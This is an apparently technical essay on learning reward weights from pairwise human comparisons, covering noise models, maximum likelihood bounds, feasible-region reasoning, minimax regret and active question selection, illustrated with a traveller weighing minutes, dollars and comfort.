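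Sadigh and colleagues prove a bound on the number of questions their method needs to converge. In simulated driving, it reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively or did not construct new ones. They also tested it in a user study. Because the simulations compared ways of asking questions, the faster learning is better evidence for well-chosen questions than for the method's model of belief.

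Bıyık notes that Bayesian learning becomes infeasible as the number of parameters grows, and therefore mostly uses linear rewards in the experiments. In a harder setting, where the answers may come from several different rewards, running several Metropolis chains gave more representative samples than running one.

### From many hypotheses to one estimate

The posterior mean is the average of the sampled weights, each counted in proportion to its probability. In the travel example it is about (0.31, 0.34, 0.35), which values a minute at $0.90. This mean happens to be consistent with all three answers, although two of the hypotheses it averages are not.

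Because the reward is additive, the expected difference in reward between two options is the mean weight vector multiplied by Δ. An agent that acts on the mean therefore chooses the option with the highest expected reward under its belief. Between 5 minutes and 5 dollars, it would choose the dollars, which have an expected reward of 1.71, compared with 1.53 for the minutes. A single estimate does not show how close this choice is, since the belief still gives a 31% chance that the minutes are better.

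But the average depends on how the designer fixed the scale. If we average the three exchange rates instead of the weights, a minute is worth $1.00. An agent choosing between saving 10 minutes and saving $9.50 would choose the money if it used the average weights, and the time if it used the average exchange rate. Averaging exchange rates is equivalent to rescaling every hypothesis so that a dollar has the same weight in each, then averaging the weights. Exact learners face a similar problem when they choose the centre of a region, and using a probability distribution doesn't remove it.

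We can also use the most probable weights, here (0.25, 0.3, 0.45), which imply a rate of $0.83 a minute. This guarantees that the estimate is a plausible hypothesis, but ignores how the rest of the probability is spread out.

### Maximum likelihood and how fast it converges

If all weights are equally probable at the outset, the most probable ones are those that make the observed answers most likely. Maximum likelihood finds these directly, without samples, by maximising

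log P(answer 1, given w) + log P(answer 2, given w) + …

The function is concave, so an algorithm that keeps moving uphill will not get stuck on a lower peak. At each step, every answer pulls the weights in the direction of its difference vector, with a strength proportional to the probability of the opposite answer under the current weights. Answers that are already likely under those weights therefore have little influence. With β = 1 and any point in the triangle allowed, the traveller's three answers lead to weights of (0.286, 0.329, 0.385), or $0.87 a minute. Under these weights, the answers have probabilities of 77%, 69% and 60%.

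The designer may not need to know β. The formula contains only the product of β and w, so if the weights can have any size, maximum likelihood estimates the respondent's consistency along with the ratios of the weights. But this works only if the answers contain some apparent mistakes. The traveller's three answers agree, so doubling any weights that fit them makes the answers more likely, and the estimate grows without limit.

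Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, place an upper limit on the size of the weights and ask how close the estimate ŵ comes to the true weights w\*. With n answers about d features, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

√((ŵ − w\*)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w\*)) ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where C is a constant and Σ, the data covariance matrix, is the average of ΔΔᵀ over all questions. The left-hand side looks complicated, but it has a simple meaning. Multiplying the error in the weights by one difference vector gives the error in one predicted reward difference. The left-hand side is the root mean square of these errors over the questions that the respondent answered. Four times as many answers halve the bound.

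The guarantee therefore covers only the kinds of trade-off that the questions tested. If every question compared only minutes and dollars, Σ would contain nothing about comfort, and the comfort weight could be badly wrong without affecting the left-hand side. Ge and colleagues point out that bounding the ordinary distance between ŵ and w\* requires the smallest eigenvalue of Σ to stay above some positive number. This eigenvalue measures how much the options differed in the direction that the questions tested least. It also falls towards zero if the options are always very similar, which makes the bound useless. Ge and colleagues extend the result to other noise models whose likelihood is curved enough.

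Even weights that meet this bound can produce bad behaviour. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which an agent that always picks the option with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many answers it has. It often picks options that rarely appeared in the comparisons and whose reward the data happen to overestimate. They correct this with a pessimistic version that discounts poorly represented options. If the data cover the relevant options well enough, this version's loss shrinks at the same rate as the bound above. To apply the discount, the agent has to keep track of how well the data support each option, in addition to the estimate.

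Zhu and colleagues meant their analysis for language models, whose developers train reward models in much the same way. A person ranks several responses, and the training procedure for OpenAI's InstructGPT splits the ranking into pairs. Four responses yield six pairs, which the procedure treats as separate answers. The researchers show that the estimate from these pairs still converges to the right weights, but that fitting the whole ranking at once gives a lower-variance estimate.

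### Why noise can add information

Ge and colleagues show that mistakes can make the weights easier to learn when the noise model is known. Suppose one option in each question is better on every feature. A respondent with no negative weights who never errs always picks that option, so the answers reveal nothing about the weights, however many are collected. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same questions are informative because how often the respondent picks the better option indicates how much better it is.

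Suppose one trip saves 2 minutes and 1 dollar compared with another that is equally comfortable. For the traveller with weights (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), the difference in reward is 0.9, so at β = 1 they pick the better trip 71% of the time. A learner that knows β and observes this frequency can infer that 2w₁ + w₂ = 0.9. This equation restricts the weights to a line across the triangle, whereas an error-free answer would not rule out any point in the triangle.

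This takes many answers. After 100 repetitions, the standard error of the frequency is about 4.5 percentage points, so the value of 0.9 is uncertain by about 0.22. The repetitions must also be independent, but few people would answer the same question a hundred times without remembering what they said before.

The larger difficulty is that the extra information comes entirely from the assumed link between how often an option is chosen and the size of the reward difference. Under the model, the traveller chooses a slower and more expensive trip 29% of the time. Most people would notice that the other trip is better in every way and almost never choose the worse one. A learner that relied on the model would then infer an enormous difference in reward, when the traveller had merely found the question easy.

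Noise also forces a learner to repeat questions, especially when the options are close in reward. If they differ by 1, the learner needs to ask about ten times to be 95% sure that the majority answer is right, and if they differ by 0.1, about 1,100 times. Ge and colleagues use such near-ties to prove that, without restrictions on which pairs come up, no method can efficiently learn to predict a respondent's true preferences under any of the common noise models. Efficient learning is possible if the pairs are sufficiently spread out. They count every wrong prediction equally, though, and an agent that picks the worse option in a near-tie loses very little reward.

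### From noisy answers back to hard constraints

Exact constraints are the limit of the noisy model as β grows. The probability of an answer approaches 1 for any weights with w·Δ > 0 and 0 for any with w·Δ < 0. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, point out that several other kinds of feedback, including demonstrations, corrections and emergency stops, yield the constraint w·Δ ≥ 0 in the same way.

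| Assumed β | Probabilities of (0.25, 0.3, 0.45), (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | Value of a minute at the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.34, 0.36, 0.29 | $0.77 |
| 1 | 0.55, 0.31, 0.14 | $0.90 |
| 3 | 0.96, 0.04, 0.00 | $0.86 |
| 10 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | $0.83 |

At β = 10, the learner has effectively eliminated the two hypotheses that contradict an answer. If it started with the whole triangle instead of three hypotheses, its belief would approach an even spread over the feasible region as β increased.

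The choice of a point still matters at this limit. The posterior mean moves to the centroid of the region, (0.264, 0.329, 0.407). Maximum likelihood moves to the largest-margin point, (0.241, 0.335, 0.424), because at high β the answer with the smallest margin dominates the sum of logarithms. A designer who gradually removes the error from the model therefore ends up with two of the rules from the exact approach and no additional reason to prefer either.

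### What a wrong noise model does

The table also shows what happens if the designer guesses β wrongly. If the traveller is careful but the designer assumes β = 0.25, the most probable hypothesis is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which contradicts one of the three answers. At low β, the learner roughly adds up the margins, and this hypothesis satisfies the first answer by 3.5, which outweighs missing the third by 1.2. If the assumed β is too high, the learner becomes confident too quickly, and a slip can do almost as much damage as it does to an exact learner.

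The form of the model can also be wrong. Under Bradley–Terry, errors are rare on easy questions, but a person may press the wrong button on any question, and a model designed to tolerate mistakes can still be very sensitive to this kind. Suppose the traveller's first question had been 40 minutes against 5 dollars, and the traveller had chosen the dollars by accident. Starting from equal probabilities at β = 1, this answer would raise the probability of the weights (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) to 99.9%. The traveller would then have to prefer 10 minutes to 5 dollars four times before (0.25, 0.3, 0.45) became at least as probable. If the model instead treated 5% of answers as random, the accident would raise the probability of the first weights only to 85%, and two correct answers would be enough.

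Neither version helps with errors that always point in the same direction. Bıyık cites evidence that people in risky situations are consistently risk-averse or risk-seeking, even when this is not the best choice. Random errors cancel out over many answers, but when the bias is consistent, more answers only narrow the learner's uncertainty around the wrong weights.

### A separate noise level for each feature

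Some mistakes come from not looking at everything. A person who watches a robot arm carry a mug of coffee may concentrate on keeping the mug upright and hardly notice how close it comes to a laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, model this by replacing the single β with a separate one for each feature in each question. For three features, the term β w·Δ becomes

β₁w₁Δ₁ + β₂w₂Δ₂ + β₃w₃Δ₃.

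If β for a feature is zero, the respondent answers as though that feature did not exist.

The comparisons alone can't determine the β values, because each β appears only multiplied by its weight. A traveller who doesn't notice comfort gives the same answers as one who doesn't care about it. If the traveller with weights of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) gave comfort half as much attention as the other features, a learner with a single β would tend towards (0.375, 0.375, 0.25). Merker and colleagues therefore set the β values by assumption. Before a question, the robot may name the features it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on them. The model then gives those features a fixed positive β and all others zero. If the robot doesn't name any features, they all get the same β.

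To decide which features to name, the robot uses the variation in earlier demonstrations to identify features that the person neglected, and a language model to identify features that are irrelevant to the task. The prior also depends on these groups. It keeps what the demonstrations revealed about the well-taught features, is flat for the neglected ones, and is concentrated near zero for the irrelevant ones. To build this prior, the robot draws Metropolis samples from the demonstration-based belief, summarises them as a Gaussian, and edits the Gaussian for the neglected and irrelevant features.

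Merker and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks in which a robot arm carries an object over a cluttered surface. They scored the posterior mean by the true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest. The new prior improved on the standard method by 13.0% after 5 questions and by 11.3% after 10, averaged over 20 combinations of neglected features. The largest gap was 30.8%, after 4 questions in one combination.

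The explanations were less consistently useful in simulation. When only one feature had been neglected, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The simulated person ignored every other feature, so the answers gave no information about how to balance the neglected feature against the rest. Because the total size of the weights was limited, the other weights shrank as the weight on that feature grew.

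In a user study with 12 participants, both the prior and the explanations significantly improved the reward that the robot recovered after 10 questions, and they worked better together than separately. Participants also found questions with an explanation easier to answer. But the robot always had correct information about which feature had been neglected, and the experimenters gave participants the four objectives to pursue. The study also didn't vary the noise model by itself, so we can't tell from it how much the separate noise levels contributed.

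Some participants' comments suggest that the assumption of zero attention is too strict. One was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to do the balancing themselves. If such a person rejects a trajectory because the mug tilts, the model has to attribute the choice to the distance from the laptop and adjusts the wrong weight.

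## Keeping the whole region: decisions that do not rest on one estimate

The linear program and the average of samples both produce one set of weights, which ranks every pair of options, including pairs whose order the respondent's answers don't determine. The third position is that a single set of weights therefore goes further than the answers support. Someone who sees only the estimate that a minute is worth $0.80 can't tell which of the agent's choices follow from the traveller's answers and which follow from the rule that picked the estimate.

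The weights matter only because of the decisions they lead to, and an agent can often decide well while the weights are still very uncertain. Suppose the traveller can cross the city by train, taxi or bus. Compared with driving, the train saves 12 minutes and $12 and adds 2 comfort points. The taxi saves 15 minutes and adds 4 comfort points, and the bus saves $18 and changes nothing else. The train has the highest reward at all three corners of the feasible region. Because the reward is linear in the weights, the train is also best everywhere else in the region. The agent can therefore book the train without knowing whether a minute is worth $0.50 or $2, or whether the taxi is better than the bus.

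### Settled and contested pairs

To find out whether the answers already determine a new pair, the learner solves two linear programs over the feasible region:

minimise w·Δ and maximise w·Δ, each subject to w·Δᵢ ≥ 0 for every answer i, w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1 and no negative weights.

Here Δ holds the features of option A minus those of option B, since nobody has chosen between them yet. If the minimum is positive, every feasible weight vector favours A, and if the maximum is negative, every one favours B. In both cases the pair is settled. If the minimum is negative and the maximum positive, the pair is contested.

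For 2 minutes plus 2 dollars against 1 comfort point, w·Δ ranges from 0.29 to 1.25, so the minutes and dollars are preferred under every weight vector in the region. This is because the traveller preferred 6 dollars to 3 comfort points, which makes 2 dollars worth at least 1 comfort point, and the 2 minutes add more value.

Every settled pair has a derivation like this. By linear programming duality, the answers can be multiplied by non-negative numbers so that they add up to Δ, apart from possible extra amounts of features that nobody dislikes. Solvers return these multipliers along with the solution. For 5 dollars against 2 minutes, the third answer implies that 2 minutes are worth at most 2 comfort points, and the second implies that 2 comfort points are worth at most 4 dollars, so 2 minutes are worth at most 4 dollars. An agent can therefore justify the choice from the traveller's answers,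 and a traveller who objects can see which answer to reconsider.

Settled pairs also don't depend on the designer's conventions. Recording money in cents, normalising the weights differently or asking the same question twice can change the estimates, but not the sign of w·Δ for any weights that fit the answers.

The drawback is that many pairs remain contested. For 17 minutes against 10 comfort points, w·Δ ranges from −3.29 to 2.80, and any saving between 10 and 40 minutes is contested against 10 comfort points. An agent that used the centroid would save the 17 minutes, while one that used the largest-margin estimate would take the 10 comfort points.

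### From pairs to a ranking

Operations researchers apply the same idea to whole lists of options and call it robust ordinal regression. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, start from an older method, UTA, in which a decision maker ranks a few familiar options. A linear program then finds one additive value function that reproduces this ranking, and that function ranks all the other options. Greco and colleagues object that when many functions fit, the choice of one is either arbitrary or left to the decision maker, who would have to interpret the functions' shapes.

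This method keeps every function compatible with the decision maker's comparisons and produces two rankings. An option is at least as good as another in the necessary ranking if every function rates it at least as high, and in the possible ranking if at least one function does. Before any comparisons, the necessary ranking contains only pairs where one option is at least as good as the other on every feature. Each informative comparison adds to the necessary ranking and removes something from the possible one, so the two converge. After each answer, the decision maker can look at the necessary ranking and add to it or reject part of it.

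Greco and colleagues let the value a feature contributes rise at any rate as the feature increases, as long as it never falls, so a fixed weight per feature is a special case. This assumes less about the decision maker but determines the preferred option in fewer pairs. For example, preferring 6 dollars to 3 comfort points would no longer imply preferring 2 dollars to 1 comfort point.

An agent also can't safely chain together preferences that each hold for only some feasible weights. For some feasible weights, 10 comfort points are worth more than 30 minutes, and for others, 11 minutes are worth more than 10 comfort points. An agent that treated both pairs as free choices could give up 30 minutes for 10 comfort points, then exchange those points for 11 minutes. It would end up 19 minutes worse off, which is a loss under all feasible weights that give time any value. An agent with a single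 estimate can't make this mistake, because fixed weights rank all options consistently. This is a good reason to keep some estimate for contested pairs, even an arbitrary one.

### Minimax regret

An agent that has to act on a contested pair can also use minimax regret, which means choosing the option with the smaller worst-case loss. If it saves the 17 minutes, the worst case is that the true weights are (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), and it gets 3.29 less reward than it would from the 10 comfort points. If it takes the comfort points, the worst case is that the true weights are (2/5, 1/5, 2/5), and it gets 2.80 less than it would from saving the time. The agent therefore takes the comfort points.

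Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use this rule to choose policies when the reward is only partly known. If V(π) is a policy's vector of expected feature totals, the definition has three steps:

regret of π under w = the largest w·V(π′) over all policies π′, minus w·V(π)

maximum regret of π = its largest regret under any feasible w

minimax regret = the smallest maximum regret of any policy

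If the chosen policy has a maximum regret of δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever feasible weights are true. Policies can also be randomized. An agent that saved the minutes with 46% probability and otherwise took the comfort points would lose at most 1.51 on average.

Most earlier work on uncertain decision problems used the maximin rule, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward. Regan and Boutilier consider it too conservative. Its choice can also depend on what the options have in common. In the travel example, the worst-case reward is 2.43 for the minutes and 2.50 for the comfort points, so maximin chooses the comfort. If both journeys came with 10 additional comfort points, the worst cases would be 6.75 for the minutes and 5.00 for the comfort, and maximin would choose the minutes. Regret would stay the same, because it depends only on the difference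 between the journeys.

However, the choice under minimax regret can depend on how we scale the weights. The rule compares losses under different sets of weights, but the answers don't determine how large a unit of reward is in each set. If we measure losses in dollars instead of normalising the weights to sum to 1, saving the minutes could cost the traveller up to $11.50 and taking the comfort points up to $14, so the rule chooses the minutes.

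| Rule | Minutes needed to outweigh 10 comfort points | Choice at 17 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 15.4 | minutes |
| Minimax regret, losses in dollars | 16.0 | minutes |
| Largest margin, answers as asked | 17.6 | comfort |
| Minimax regret, weights summing to 1 | 17.9 | comfort |

Both versions of minimax regret keep their guarantees, but the guarantees differ. Measuring regret in dollars is better if the traveller can make sense of a loss in dollars, which the designer has to judge.

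For policies, the rule also takes a lot of computation, because there are infinitely many combinations of weights and rival policies to guard against. Regan and Boutilier's algorithm keeps a short list of these combinations. A linear program finds the policy with the lowest maximum regret against the list, then a second program finds the weights and rival that give this policy the highest regret and adds them. The algorithm stops when the second program finds no combination with higher regret than those already on the list. The second program needs a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state, which restricts the exact method to small problems. Dropping the yes-or-no requirement made the algorithm much faster, with average errors well under 10%.

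Regan and Boutilier tested the method on 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions. Each of the 50 state-action pairs had its own unknown reward, which makes the reward additive, with one visit-count feature per pair. A simulated respondent answered whether a given reward exceeded a given value. After fewer than 100 questions on average, the maximum regret was zero, which proved that the chosen policy was optimal, even though the possible ranges of the rewards still had 67.8% of their original total width. A strategy that always asked about the widest range reduced the total width to 15.6%, but its regret fell more slowly.

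In a larger example, the agent divided computing resources between two servers and had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the combinations. The respondent made no mistakes in any of these tests, and Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work.

### A set of rewards without a model of error

*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, by Kim and colleagues, also replaces the single reward with a feasible set, partly to avoid assuming a particular model of how people choose. For each comparison, the reward of the rejected trajectory may exceed that of the chosen one by at most ε. A positive ε tolerates some mistakes, while a negative ε requires the chosen trajectory's reward to be higher by a margin. Like Regan and Boutilier, Kim and colleagues give each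 state-action pair its own reward, which they keep between −1 and 1. The set is defined by linear constraints, so they can add evidence from demonstrations as further constraints of the same kind.

Maximum likelihood can rank the wrong option first even when the respondent never errs. Suppose there are three options and almost all the questions compare the worst two. Maximum likelihood with a limit on the size of the rewards then uses most of the allowed range to widen the gap between those two. If that comparison is more than about 40 times as common as the one between the best two, the estimate places the second-best option first, even though the respondent has chosen the best option over it. The pessimistic version proposed by Zhu and colleagues makes the same mistake. A linear program with a strict margin avoids it with only one answer about the best two. But if that one answer were a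 slip, the linear program would get their order wrong, while a method that tolerates errors might not.

Kim and colleagues also give a guarantee for new comparisons from the same source. With n answers and probability at least 1 − δ, a reward in the set violates a new answer by ε or more at most

√(log(1/δ) / (2n))

of the time. For 1,000 answers and δ = 5%, this is 3.9%. However, the proof treats the reward as fixed before the answers arrive, whereas which rewards belong to the set depends on those answers. A guarantee for every reward in the set at once would also have to take account of the number of features.

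In simulations with 10 states and 2 actions, repeated 200 times for each sample size, the linear program's errors fell faster than those of Zhu and colleagues' method as the sample grew. The simulated respondent never erred, which suits the linear program's hard constraints but violates the Bradley–Terry model that Zhu and colleagues' method assumes. To obtain a policy, Kim and colleagues had to select one reward from the region, which they did by optimising an arbitrary objective. The experiment therefore tested a single reward from the region, as the experiments with exact answers did.

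### Many weights, one best path

The train example had many feasible weights but only one best journey. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, base a learning method on this. They call two weight vectors equivalent if the same path is optimal under both, and an equivalence region contains all the weights that share an optimal path. Their robot crosses a factory where a user has marked roads, speed limits and areas to avoid. Each weight describes how much time the robot would have to save to justify breaking a rule. Because the map allows only finitely many paths, there are finitely many equivalence regions, and the learner can assign a probability to each region instead of to a continuum of weights.

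The pattern also appears when the robot can move continuously. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) evaluate learned weights by how much worse the resulting path is than the best one, judged by the true weights. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car on a three-lane road. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the paths clustered around a few values.

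They then tested which kind of error predicts behaviour in new situations. They generated 40 simulated users with 200 estimates for each, and created five test scenarios by changing the starting state of another car. Path error in the original scenario had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the new ones, while weight error had a correlation of only 0.28. With additional features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

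A third task had 19 weights, for 18 marked areas and travel time, but the researchers' sampling found only 5 to 32 different optimal paths, depending on where the robot started and finished. In 200 simulated trials, the better of two ways of choosing questions found the best path almost every time after five answers, although its estimates of the weights were still poor and inconsistent. Weights that are equivalent for one journey may not be equivalent for another. Neither error predicted performance between other locations, because a route through one part of the building gives little information about the areas elsewhere.

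Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020), in *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, tried the approach with 31 people. Participants drew traffic rules on a map of an industrial site, 21 on average, then answered up to 20 questions. Each question compared the best route so far with an alternative that might break some rules. All but one participant accepted at least one alternative, and the average acceptance rate was 44%. Routes initially took 1.81 times as long as they would have without rules, and 1.55 times as long after the questions.

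The shorter routes alone do not show that participants preferred the final settings, because the learner began with the strictest possible weights and could only relax them, which made faster routes likely. Participants' average rating of how well they had specified the robot's behaviour stayed between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10 throughout the study.

### When an agent needs one reward

The main practical objection to keeping the whole region is that reinforcement learning trains a policy on a single reward. Kim and colleagues accept that a feasible set is not enough for this, and when they have demonstrations, they suggest choosing the reward in the set that maximises the gap between the expert's behaviour and that of a random policy. In the user study, 20 questions did not always leave a single equivalence region, so Wilde and colleagues chose the feasible weights with the largest sum, which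 kept the participants' rules as strict as their answers allowed.

A designer who keeps the region can still train a policy on a single estimate. Every point in the region agrees with every settled pair, so the choice of point doesn't affect those pairs. The region adds information about the rest. After training, the designer can calculate the policy's maximum regret over all the feasible weights. If this is zero, no further answer could lead to a better policy, and the learner can stop asking questions. Wilde and colleagues use a similar test, which stops the questions when all the remaining weights are equivalent. If the maximum regret is above zero, it is an upper limit on how much further questions could improve the policy.

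A policy's regret is greatest at a corner of the region. In the travel example, the designer could find this maximum by training one more policy for each of the three corners. With many features, there are far too many corners to do this. Checking only some of them can prove that the answers leave room for improvement, but can't rule it out.

The test also applies only to the tasks the designer has checked. If the factory adds a loading dock, weights that used to produce the same routes may produce different ones. If the designer kept the region, they can run the test again without going back to the original answers, as they would have to if they had kept only the estimate.

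The test's most important assumption is that the answers are correct. If a wrong answer excludes the true weights, the two linear programs can settle a pair in favour of the worse option. With noisy answers, an agent can instead treat a pair as settled when, say, 95% of its sampled hypotheses agree, but the result then depends on the noise model that produced the samples.

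## Which comparisons to ask, and how fast the region shrinks

Both the questions a learner asks and how it uses the answers affect how quickly it narrows down the weights. A well-chosen question can halve the feasible region, but an exact learner gains no information from a question whose answer already follows from earlier ones. Choosing questions well matters most when the respondent is human, because people will answer only a limited number of them.

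### Given and chosen comparisons

Many datasets consist of pairs the learner did not choose. Ge and colleagues compare this case with one where the learner constructs every pair. They also separate the goal of predicting the respondent's answers from that of recovering the weights.

With given pairs and exact answers, prediction is the easier goal. If there are m features, a learner needs on the order of

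(m + log(1/δ)) / ε

answers to predict all but a share ε of new ones correctly, with probability at least 1 − δ. The new pairs must come from the same source as the old ones.

The weights may remain unknown however many answers there are. If one option in every pair is better on all features, a traveller who cares only about time, with weights (1, 0, 0), gives the same answers as one who cares only about money, with weights (0, 1, 0). These two vectors are √2 apart, so any estimate is at least √2/2, or about 0.71, from one of them. Any estimate with non-negative weights would still predict every answer to pairs of this kind.

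Real data are rarely this uninformative, but they often have a milder form of the problem. If the faster trains in a dataset are usually also more comfortable, the answers give little information about how many minutes a comfort point is worth.

### Halving one direction at a time

Ge and colleagues prove that when the learner can choose the pairs and the answers are exact, on the order of m log(√m/ε) questions are enough to bring the estimated weights within distance ε of the true ones.

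The algorithm is a binary search. With three features, the possible weights form a triangle, which has two directions to search. The learner measures the region's length along one direction and finds the line that crosses it halfway. It then constructs a question whose border is that line, using a vector perpendicular to the plane through the line and the origin. The vector's positive entries become the features of one option, and its negative entries, with their signs reversed, become those of the other. Each answer halves the remaining length. Once the region is short enough in one direction, the learner moves on to the next.

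The learner narrows the region containing the true weights until it fits in a small box with sides of length 2ε/√(m − 1). Every point in this box is within ε of its centre, so the centre can be used as the estimate. For three features and ε = 0.01, the sides are about 0.014 long. The triangle of possible weights is at most √2 across, so the learner has to reduce its length in each direction by a factor of up to 100, which takes seven halvings. At one question per halving, the two directions take 14 questions, and an estimate ten times as accurate takes only 20. The proof assumes that each answer removes only two-fifths of the length, to allow for options whose features are slightly off target. This increases the number of questions but doesn't change its order of growth.

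No other method can do much better when each answer only picks one of two options. Such a method can distinguish at most 2ᵏ groups of weights with k answers, and the number of small boxes needed to fill the region grows like (1/ε)^(m−1). For a fixed number of features, the number of questions must therefore grow at least in proportion to (m − 1) log(1/ε). To handle mistaken answers, Ge and colleagues repeat each question and use the majority answer.

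### Cutting through the centre

Cutting-plane methods, from convex optimisation, are designed to shrink the region's volume instead of its length in each direction. They place every border through some centre of the region, so either choice by the respondent rules out a substantial part of it.

For the centroid, the guarantee is precise. The mathematician Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that a flat cut through the centroid of a convex region leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on either side. At most about 63% can therefore remain after an answer. The worst case is a cone cut parallel to its base. In k dimensions, the centroid of a cone lies k/(k + 1) of the way from the tip to the base. The part at the tip is a smaller copy of the whole cone, with a share of the volume equal to

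(k/(k + 1))ᵏ.

This is 4/9 for a triangle and falls towards 1/e as the number of dimensions grows. No other convex shape splits more unevenly.

In the travel example, the centroid after three answers is (0.264, 0.329, 0.407), which makes 10 minutes worth $8.04. Suppose the next question asks the traveller to choose between 10 minutes and $8.04. Choosing the minutes leaves 45% of the remaining region, and choosing the money leaves 55%.

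With many features, the centroid takes too long to calculate exactly, so practical methods use a substitute. Around the analytic centre, we can draw an ellipsoid that fits inside the region, and an enlarged copy of the same ellipsoid contains the whole region. A cut through the centre therefore can't just trim an edge. But the enlargement needed grows with the number of constraints, so the guarantee weakens as answers accumulate, unless the method discards constraints that have stopped mattering. The volumetric centre, where the inner ellipsoid is largest, minimises

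log det( Σ ΔΔᵀ / (w·Δ)² ),

where the sum runs over the constraints. Shi and Knox print this function with a minus sign, which would push the point towards the border instead of away from it.

Shi and Knox start with a box in which every weight lies between 0 and 1, and they put each border through one of these centres. The number of questions grows at most in proportion to m log κ, where κ = mR/ε, R is the size of the starting box and ε is the error the designer will tolerate.

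The bound follows from comparing volumes. The starting box has a volume on the order of Rᵐ, and a ball of radius ε has a volume of at least about (ε/√m)ᵐ. The logarithm of the ratio of these volumes is at most about m log κ. If every answer removes a fixed share of the remaining volume, the number of answers needed to shrink the box's volume to the ball's is proportional to that logarithm. Shi and Knox list the same bound for both centres. It holds for the volumetric centre, but David Atkinson and Pravin Vaidya's original 1995 analysis of the analytic-centre method has (log κ)² instead of log κ.

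A region with a small volume can still be long and thin, so the weights may still be inaccurate. With three or more features, infinitely many borders pass through the same centre, and Shi and Knox specify the point but not the direction of the cut. In an ordinary cutting-plane problem the direction is given, but here the learner must choose it. A learner that only asked about minutes and dollars could put every border through the centre and roughly halve the region each time. If it found that a minute was worth $0.80, a comfort point could still be worth anything from $0.80 to $2. Ge and colleagues' bisection avoids this by working through each direction in turn.

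Shi and Knox report no experiment, so the bound is the only evidence for their method. But marketing researchers tested a closely related idea on consumers more than 20 years ago in conjoint analysis, where people compare products and analysts use the answers to estimate how much each product feature is worth to them. Olivier Toubia, John Hauser and Duncan Simester helped develop a polyhedral version, which computes the region's analytic centre, fits an ellipsoid around it, and cuts across the ellipsoid's longest axis. This makes long, thin regions less likely.

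Toubia, Simester, Hauser and Dahan (2003), in *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, tested the method with 330 respondents, who also chose a real laptop bag worth about $100. The results favored the polyhedral questions over established designs for predicting both further answers and which bag people took. In simulations with many questions, though, well-designed fixed questionnaires sometimes did better. The respondents also indicated how strongly they preferred an option, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when people say only which option they prefer.

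### Scoring questions when answers are noisy

An even cut may produce a question that a person can't answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot learning how fast it should move, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Splitting this range in half leads the robot to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which few people could tell apart.

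The problem affects volume removal, the rule that Sadigh and colleagues used to choose questions. When the learner multiplies its belief by the likelihood of an answer, the total falls below 1 until it rescales the results. The rule chooses the question with the largest expected fall. If p(w) is the probability that a respondent with weights w picks option A, and p̄ is its average over the current belief, the score is

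volume removal = 1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)².

The volume removal score is highest when p̄, the learner's predicted probability that the respondent picks A, is 0.5, so it favours questions whose answers the learner can't predict. An answer may be unpredictable because half the plausible weights clearly favour A and the other half B, or because the options are so similar that every respondent would choose at random. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases. If the two options are identical, either answer halves the probability of every set of weights. The total falls by half, which gives the best possible score, but after rescaling, the belief is unchanged.

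Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that this also weakens the earlier guarantee for volume removal. The guarantee concerns the volume removed before rescaling, so it indicates little about how much the robot learns. Volume removal has still worked well in practice. The 2019 paper attributes this to the optimiser's failure to find the best-scoring question. The optimiser tends to stop at another local optimum, which is usually more informative.

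Bıyık and colleagues replace volume removal with information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights:

information gain = h(p̄) − average of h(p(w)),

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the respondent's own. The score is high when the learner can't predict the answer but the respondent, whatever their weights, would find it easy. For identical options the two terms are equal and the score is zero.

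A learner can also choose questions without a noise model. The minimum and maximum linear programs give the range of w·Δ over the feasible region, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this range to select the next comparison. One way to turn it into a disagreement score is

disagreement = the smaller of (maximum of w·Δ) and (−minimum of w·Δ).

If this is positive, it equals the minimax regret of choosing between the two options without asking. If it is zero or negative, the pair is already settled.

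The table shows all three scores applied to the earlier hypotheses about the traveller, (0.25, 0.3, 0.45), (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), with equal probabilities and β = 1.

| Question | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical options | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 minute or 1 dollar | 0.498 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 10 minutes or 10 dollars | 0.488 | 0.47 | 2.0 |
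| 10 minutes or 5 dollars | 0.477 | 0.45 | 2.0 |
| 100 minutes or 100 dollars | 0.446 | 0.90 | 20 |

Volume removal prefers the identical options to every real question and gives its lowest score to the question with the most information.

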